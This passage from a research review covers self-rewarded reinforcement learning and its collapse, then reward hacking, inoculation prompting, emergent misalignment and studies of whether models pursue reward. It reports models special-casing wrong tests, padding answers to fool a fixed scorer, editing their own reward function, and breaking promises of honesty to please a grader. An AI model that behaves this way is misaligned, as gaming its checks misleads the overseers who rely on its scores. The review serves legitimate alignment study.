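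*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that entropy minimisation improved models from several families on maths and science tests. Some of the largest gains were for Qwen2.5-Math models that had started at or near zero because they struggled to follow the instructions, so those gains are weak evidence of better reasoning. The paper also found that confidence correlated most strongly with accuracy in the last few tokens of an answer. An average over a whole answer therefore probably includes a lot of confidence that has little to do with correctness.

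### Other model families

Zuo and colleagues reported gains from voting on models from several companies, although Qwen models usually gained most.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7% → 83.4% | 12.9% → 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5% → 80.5% | 7.9% → 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.6% → 63.7% | 4.6% → 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% → 61.6% | 6.0% → 13.3% |
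| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 42.3% → 52.4% | 1.9% → 2.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 40.8% → 51.0% | 0.8% → 0% |

The Mistral model was right on fewer than 1% of its AIME attempts, so the answer with the most votes was almost never correct.

When Shao and colleagues ran the same method on ten models, it rarely helped the ones outside the Qwen family. Differences in settings may explain part of the disagreement, since some of Zuo and colleagues' own runs on AIME failed when they used a different sampling temperature or batch size.

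Three studies that used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct suggest that reports also differ because some train the model on the test questions and others don't. In Zuo's study, the model gained 17.7 points on MATH-500 after training on the MATH-500 questions. Zhao and colleagues trained it with votes on separate problems, and it gained 3.6 points, compared with 5.8 from correct rewards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also used separate problems but trained for longer, and the model's scores stayed flat or fell. It is evidently easier for this model to become more consistent on the test questions than to learn something from votes that helps with new ones.

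Rahman and colleagues found that only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with voting, on both maths and science. They also tested how many wrong labels each model could tolerate by replacing correct answers with the model's own most common mistake, which is the label a failed vote produces. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% wrong labels, while Llama models got worse when 50% or more were wrong. Qwen's tolerance is weak evidence that the remaining correct labels were enough, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already improved in Shao's experiments when every label was wrong. Llama's limit is more informative because it suggests that an ordinary model can learn from votes that are right most of the time.

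Self-certainty also has some support outside Qwen. In Zhao's tests, training with it raised an OLMo-2 model's MATH-500 score from 30.2% to 37.2%, compared with 37.4% for training with correct rewards. But self-certainty did not raise Llama-3.2-3B-Base's score from near zero, probably because that model had not learned to handle the chat format.

### Rise and collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards based on a vote among 32 of its own answers to each question, then tested it on separate competition problems. When the training problems came from MATH or past AIME papers, the model's best score matched that of a model trained on correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, both models initially improved at about the same rate. The model trained on votes peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the other model's final performance, and then got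 much worse while the other kept improving. With 16 problems per update, it peaked around halfway through its first pass over the data. On MATH, the collapse came after more than two passes.

The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had begun to answer almost every question with essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer.

The collapse depends on a shortcut that works for every question. In the ten-answer example, the average reward from the vote is 0.6 per answer. If the model always answers 0, every answer matches the majority and receives a reward of 1. Wrong votes on individual questions can't explain the collapse, because in the 100-question example the score rose to 70% even though the model converged on 30 wrong answers.

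The model could collapse gradually. On a hard question with scattered answers, a default such as 0 might win with two or three votes out of ten, and rewarding it there could make it more likely on other questions. This would explain why the model collapsed sooner on harder problems, and why Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on only the 30 AIME questions. In that run, the model came to give the same answer each time it saw a question, for nearly every question. All the answers in a group then earned the same reward, so the updates changed almost nothing.

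Rahman and colleagues observed the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. Rewards based on voting brought temporary gains, but the model converged on a single output after about 500 updates. Rewards based on self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried.

That conflicts with Zhao and colleagues, who describe self-certainty as resistant to such exploitation. The length of training is a likely reason. With 128 problems per update, one pass through their 7,500 problems took only about 59 updates. They did find that other confidence rewards failed sooner, each in its own way:

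- With entropy minimisation, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up repeating one character after a few updates. Repetition is an easy way to reduce entropy, because the next token is then nearly certain. Qwen2.5-3B first reached about the same peak as with self-certainty, then declined steadily.
- Rewarding the total log-probability of an answer made the answers shrink. If every token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens score −1.05 and a hundred score −10.5, so the model can earn more by writing less.
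- Dividing that total by the number of tokens removed the preference for short answers, but the model then earned more by writing longer ones, and training became unstable.

### Delaying the collapse

One remedy is to keep the labels fixed during training. Shafayat and colleagues did this by taking all the votes beforehand. The model performed about as well as with changing labels, and training was much more stable. Shao's majority-vote run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B also used fixed labels, which may be one reason it showed no such collapse in 300 steps.

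Freezing the source of the reward had the opposite effect when the reward was self-certainty. Zhao and colleagues used a fixed copy of the original model to score confidence, and within about 100 updates the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. The fixed copy gave this padding high scores, and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the scorer changed along with the model. The difference makes sense because only one answer to each question matches a fixed label, whereas a fixed scorer rates any text, so the model can find text that the scorer overrates.

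Training on easier questions also helps prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of the DAPO problems on which the model's answers agreed most, a selection that requires no answer key. The model did not collapse during three passes through this subset, or about 1,100 updates, and it performed about as well as one trained with correct answers on the full set. High agreement usually means that the majority answer is correct, and it makes a default answer less likely to become the majority.

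Several methods from 2026 build on the same idea. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes voting for reducing dozens of answers to a single label and discarding the rest of their distribution. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) factors in how reliable the vote is on each question, and notes that the field still lacks a formal account of when such labels can be trusted.

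These methods should reduce the damage from close votes. They cannot detect a mistake that the model makes consistently, because the model's answers alone don't show whether it is confidently right or confidently wrong.

Rahman and colleagues changed the starting model instead. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Base on worked solutions to 43,500 maths problems before reinforcement learning. The model then improved with majority voting, and improved much more if it had also trained beforehand on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Majority voting did not work after fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions. They argue that a model has to reach its answers through reasoning that supports them, or it will memorise whatever label it gets. However, the researchers kept only worked solutions with correct final answers, so the fine-tuning data still depended on an outside check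 of correctness.

### What an outside check adds

Rewarding a model for agreement among its own answers can replace a correct checker on questions where its most common answer is right but it does not yet give that answer reliably. This works until the model answers those questions consistently or learns an easier way to make its answers match. In these experiments, that took from a few updates to more than a thousand, depending on the reward, the model and the difficulty of the problems.

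An outside check can reward a correct answer that is in the minority. In the ten-answer example, a checker gives each response with the correct answer (10) an advantage of +2.00, while the vote gives it −1.22. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such a check to the vote. Evidence from an outside tool can shift the consensus away from a popular wrong answer, which could otherwise gain a larger share of the votes in each round.

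The check doesn't have to cover every question. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to decide when to stop training. Scores on different tests peaked at nearly the same point in training, so this small set was enough to keep most of the gain. The researchers never used these answers to compute rewards, but they needed them to detect when a rising reward no longer reflected better mathematics.

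Training on self-generated rewards first may also make later training on correct rewards more effective. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with self-certainty for one pass and correct rewards for the next, it scored 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with correct rewards. Averaging the two kinds of advantage throughout training gave 63.2%, no better than correct rewards alone. These are small differences between single reported scores, so repeated runs are needed to confirm that the order helps.

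## Identical rewards that produce different behaviour

Even an external check that never makes a mistake does not determine what a model learns from it. Researchers have scored answers the same way and still produced models that behave differently, by changing the instructions attached to the answers or the starting model. These experiments are also relevant to an older dispute about whether a trained model comes to pursue reward itself.

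Most of this work concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, if a program tests a sorting function on three lists, a model can write code that recognises those lists and returns stored answers.

### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to produce a model that cheats without ever rewarding it for cheating. They used short coding problems, each with at least one wrong test case. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected the answer 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A correct function fails that test, so a model can pass every test only by adding a special case for those numbers.

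GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first solved the problems under a system prompt (standing instructions before the user's message) that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case incorrect tests. It cheated in 28% of its solutions. The researchers then sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and used a language model as a judge to remove remaining cheats. They also read many of the solutions and caught two or three cheats that the judge had missed. Finally, they deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the 146 honest solutions.

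On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original. A control model, which was trained on honest solutions with the system prompt still in place, cheated less often than the original. A perfect checker would have approved every answer in both training sets.

The most likely explanation lies in the reasoning the model wrote before each program. In half of the honest solutions, the model mentioned the test cases. In 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that a test was wrong. In one, it noted that it could add a condition to work around the incorrect expectations, then wrote the correct function anyway. Without the system prompt, this reasoning looked like the model's own idea of how to approach an ordinary problem.

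Azarbal and colleagues considered another explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a copy of itself, even if the text has no visible connection to the trait. This should work poorly between different models, so they fine-tuned other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. But in every model, deleting the system prompt led to more cheating than keeping it, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

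Nobody has trained a model on the programs alone, with the reasoning removed, to see how much of the effect depends on the reasoning. The researchers agreed that this control would be valuable. They tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the mechanism is almost certainly not why commercial models cheat.

### Why the reasoning is reinforced too

If *x* is the prompt, *z* the reasoning and *c* the program, the gradient that makes a complete answer more likely has two parts:

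$$\nabla\ln\pi(z,c\mid x)=\nabla\ln\pi(z\mid x)+\nabla\ln\pi(c\mid x,z)$$

The checker scores only the program, *c*, but training applies that score to both the program and the reasoning before it. Rewarding an honest program therefore reinforces whatever reasoning preceded it, including thoughts about cheating.

Training on honest answers can increase cheating, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model thinks about passing the tests in 10% of its answers. It cheats in 60% of those and in 5% of the rest, so it cheats in 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 10.5% of all answers. It is then trained on honest answers, half of which contain such thoughts. Training raises the share of answers with these thoughts to 50% and lowers the two cheating rates to 40% and 3%. The model now cheats in 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 21.5% of its answers, about twice as often as before, even though it has become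 less likely to cheat both with and without such thoughts.

A model that already reasons about the tests in 90% of its answers would start with a cheating rate of 54.5%, and the same training would lower it to 21.5%. This pattern separated GPT-4o from the two GPT-4.1 models.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same checker should instead make thoughts about the tests rarer, because it rewards honest answers. In the example, only about 4.5% of the first model's own honest answers contain such thoughts, compared with 10% of all its answers. The surplus of these thoughts in the experiment came from a system prompt that the model never saw during training. A correct reward is therefore less dangerous in normal use than the result might suggest, unless thinking about the tests also helps a model write honest programs.

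Turner regards the experiment as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A reader commenting on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* distinguishes the written reasoning from the internal process that produced it. The update makes the written reasoning more likely, but it does so through whichever weight changes achieve this most easily, and these need not strengthen the original process. Several internal processes can lead to the same text, and neither the score nor the text determines which of them the update strengthens.

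### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, researchers add a request for bad behaviour to the training data, rather than deleting one, and leave it out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this separately, in two papers that share the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Both used supervised fine-tuning, which gives every answer in the data the same positive weight, so the scoring could not explain any difference between their models.

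Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to a set of school maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example, the model learned to write in capitals but answered in English. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals. The Spanish instruction also reduced GPT-4.1's use of capitals, but it didn't have this effect on a smaller Qwen model.

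Tan and colleagues then turned to emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit also behaves badly elsewhere, for instance by expressing hostility to humans. Fine-tuning on insecure code or examples of reward hacking has this effect. They found that even training a model to express odd tastes, such as saying its favourite music was out-of-tune recorder solos, led it to give some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, while the model still learned the narrow habit.

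Any added text makes training differ from testing, so controls are needed to tell whether a prompt's content matters. On insecure code, a prompt that described the hidden errors worked. A meaningless string did not, and neither did a placebo with almost the same wording but no mention of errors, so what the instruction asked for was evidently important.

Wichers and colleagues found the same in four other settings. They also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted habit before training and compared this with how well the instruction protected the model.

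| Unwanted habit in the training answers | Model | Instruction added | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that works only on the visible test | Mixtral | Write code that passes this test and fails others | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with the user's solution | Gemma 2B | The user's solution is correct | 0.57 |
| Higher ratings for restaurant reviews that mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B | Rate those reviews higher | 0.90 |
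| Insulting replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B | Write a mean reply | 0.69 |

The coding experiment also included training Qwen 2 7B only on hacked solutions. With two of the four inoculation instructions, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, probably because it had learned to follow the format and write valid Python. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid C#, worked much worse.

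The method is sensitive to wording. Telling Gemma to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced its later flattery, but "respond as if" was far less effective. The method also requires knowing in advance which behaviour to prevent.

### Why a request reduces learning

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. The gradient supports this. In a choice between two options, the push towards the option in the data is 1 minus its current probability, as it was for the two-action policy. If a model answers in Spanish with probability 0.02, a Spanish training example pushes with a strength of 0.98. If an instruction has raised that probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05. The instruction doesn't cover capital letters, so the push towards them keeps its full strength.

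Another experiment tested the explanation more directly. The researchers first taught a Qwen model to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob." and in capitals when it was "You are Alice." They then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish answers. Using "You are Bob." as the system prompt during this fine-tuning protected the model against learning Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, even though the words have no natural connection with Spanish. "You are Alice." protected it less well against learning to write in capitals, and the researchers could not explain why.

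One of Wichers's results fits this explanation less well. None of the instructions got the untrained Qwen 2 model to hack, yet they still worked as inoculations. An instruction could make a hacked answer less surprising by raising its probability from one in a billion to one in a million, without any hack appearing in a test. But Qwen 2 may also have learned during fine-tuning to associate hacks with the instruction. In that case, the instruction worked by making the habit conditional on it rather than by making hacks less surprising at the start.

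### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

If a model learns to misbehave only under certain instructions, similar instructions should revive the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that after inoculation, a system prompt that merely mentioned the security of the code could still bring out broad misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave on request. Tan's team originally said in their subtitle that the method can "suppress" traits, but in the ICLR 2026 version of *Inoculation Prompting* they say only that it can "reduce trait expression".

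*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used training instructions that contained an invented word for a quarantined environment. On tests similar to its training, the model's misalignment score rose from 0.21 without any cue to 0.51 with the quarantine cue. On other tests, it rose from 0.17 to 0.37. Cues with a similar meaning, such as mentions of a sandbox or a simulation, also raised the scores, but by less. Even a negated version of the instruction often brought out the behaviour, so the model had learned to respond to the word more than to the meaning of the sentence.

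*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined the model's internal activity just before it answered. Prompts revived a behaviour most strongly when they put the network in a state similar to its state during inoculated training. This similarity predicted revival better than similarity of wording. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but it fits the idea that training attaches a behaviour to an internal context.

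Researchers are trying to narrow that context. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. The clean examples get neutral, unrelated or contradictory prompts, so the model can learn to show the trait only when actually asked. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to elicit the trait they were meant to prevent, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests. It proposes replacing the prompts with adapters, which are small sets of added weights. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* replicated the benefit of inoculation in models of 6.9 billion parameters, some of which had been trained on text selected to encourage good behaviour. The effect was the same across the models to within three percentage points.

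### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

These inoculation experiments had no reward signal, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Azarbal describes recontextualization, a related method that is closer to reinforcement learning. The model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the algorithm then reinforces them under a prompt that tolerates it. Tan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the approach can reduce reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

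In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study of misalignment that arises from reward hacking. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), it is among the studies showing that training on overt hacking can increase misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. The study also used inoculation prompting, which Højmark and colleagues describe as a partial remedy that narrows the gap between what developers ask for and what they reward. Two models may write the same code and get the same score, but one that hacks after being told that hacking is acceptable has followed its instructions, whereas one that hacks when told to solve the problem has learned to ignore them.

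The starting model also matters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The same grader caused misalignment in many areas, and caused much more in models trained only to be helpful than in models that had also had safety training. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. This is plausible because reinforcement learning reinforces answers that the model itself produces. If one model gives wrong answers by making mistakes and another by deceiving the user, the same reward strengthens different habits.

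Attempts to reproduce the spread from reward hacking to misalignment have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an apparently partly successful attempt using open-source software and DAPO, a variant of GRPO. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models became frequent hackers without becoming broadly misaligned. They seemed to have learned to seek the appearance of success, and did so mainly on tasks similar to their training tasks. The two outcomes are compatible if the spread depends on what a model already associates with cheating.

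*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a reason why bad behaviour sometimes spreads beyond the area in which a model learned it. Models can learn to behave badly in only one area, but behaving badly in general is a more stable and efficient solution, so training tends to produce it. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict emergent misalignment, which suggests that no one could have deduced much about it from the training data or the scores alone.

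### Does a trained model pursue reward?

A reward can influence learning without becoming the model's goal. *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, a 2022 essay by Alex Turner (TurnTrout), argues that reward is a signal that changes the network and "chisels" ways of thinking into the agent, which then acts on them. Turner was responding to some prominent writers on AI risk, who had assumed that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward more or less by definition.

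He also predicted that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning would not come to value the reward signal above everything else. He argued that training can strengthen only the thoughts an agent already has, and an agent that knows nothing about its reward early in training can't have thoughts about getting it. By the time it understood the concept, it would have acquired other goals. People similarly come to value friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

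The independent writer Gwern objected that this confuses a training algorithm with the thing it trains. An algorithm that trains a fixed habit can also train a recurrent network like Wang's and Duan's, which adapts to new rewards with its weights frozen. So an algorithm that doesn't represent reward as a goal can produce a learner that optimises reward. He argues that language models can also become agents by learning from enough text written by agents, whatever the training algorithm is called. In his view, whether a system optimises reward depends on its data, size and environment, so there is no general rule.

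Gwern's example refutes the claim that this kind of training can only produce fixed habits. It is weaker evidence about the network's goals, because the network may use reward only as a clue to which arm is correct.

Turner argues in a later essay that frequent reward hacking by language models does not disprove his 2022 argument, although many people thought it did. He says the term covers two things. In specification gaming, the model finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring output, such as code with the expected test results written into it. In reward optimisation, the model tries to increase the score for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates the score. He says that almost all observed cases are specification gaming, which that argument did not rule out. He also cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic study in which researchers tried to lead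 Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Turner has given up part of his original argument. A language model learns about reward from its pretraining text, so reasoning about reward can occur from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen it. The text may also include claims that advanced AI systems always seek reward, and the model may come to act accordingly. Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still expects that standard training won't produce it spontaneously.

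The low rate of tampering only weakly supports this. A model could care strongly about its grader's approval and still try to earn it through its answers, the only method that training has reinforced. Turner himself notes that there were no experimental data on reward optimisation apart from those on tampering.

### Telling a goal from a habit

Specification gaming can't settle the question because at least three kinds of model would do it. One pursues reward, one pursues success at the task but understands success as passing the tests, and one repeats whatever earned reward before. Their behaviour should differ after a change that the model knows about:

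| Change after training | Pursues reward | Pursues task success | Repeats rewarded habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards something other than the task | Follows the grader | Does the task | Acts as before |
| The old method no longer completes the task | Finds a new method if the grader rewards it | Finds a new method | Acts as before |
| A high score is available without doing the task | Takes the score | Does the task | Takes it only if it resembles something rewarded before |

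A model's own explanations are less useful. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AI, seeking reward as a means to something else, or seeking reward for its own sake.

Turner has stated what result would prove his prediction wrong. When a model could either get a higher score or complete the task, but not both, it would have to choose the score in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks. This would have to happen after standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples telling the model to maximise reward. The model would also have to try to influence the score itself, for instance by deceiving whatever assigns it. A stricter version of his test also requires evidence that the behaviour came from reinforcement learning and not from stories about misbehaving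 AI. One way to provide this evidence would be to train a model without any text about AI.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The best test so far uses the first change in the table. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They measure it by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If the two copies behave differently, their beliefs about these preferences must be responsible.

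Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models can recognise that as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so reward-seeking reasoning led to a choice that looked innocent.

The researchers studied two checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, in a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

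| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both copies of each checkpoint had been through the same reinforcement learning, so a fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain the difference between them. A simple wish to please the company can't explain it either, because according to the documents, the company's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

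The late checkpoint might have become better at acting on whatever it had read, regardless of whom the documents were about. A second set of tests addresses this possibility. The researchers invented preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and assigned them to graders, users or developers. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little. The researchers did not run that comparison for the broken promises, and the trend towards the grader varied between evaluations.

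Training a model to hack its rewards also made it more sensitive to the grader. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and by 86 points in a version trained to hack tests. Hacking may therefore begin as a way of producing certain outputs and become a more general pursuit of whatever the grader rewards, which would blur Turner's distinction between specification gaming and reward optimisation.

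Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with more training, because working out what the grader rewards scores well in almost any environment. They add that ordinary correction may not remove it. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model get the same scores, so training cannot favour either.

The results don't yet meet Turner's conditions. The two tests measure which kind of output a model chooses, and choosing the output the grader prefers is different from trying to change the score itself. The definition also leaves open whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect another goal, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. Before its reinforcement learning began, o3, like other language models, had presumably been trained on a lot of text about AI systems that seek reward. The increase during training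 therefore shows that reinforcement learning strengthened the tendency, but not whether it could have created the tendency in a model that had never been trained on text about reward.
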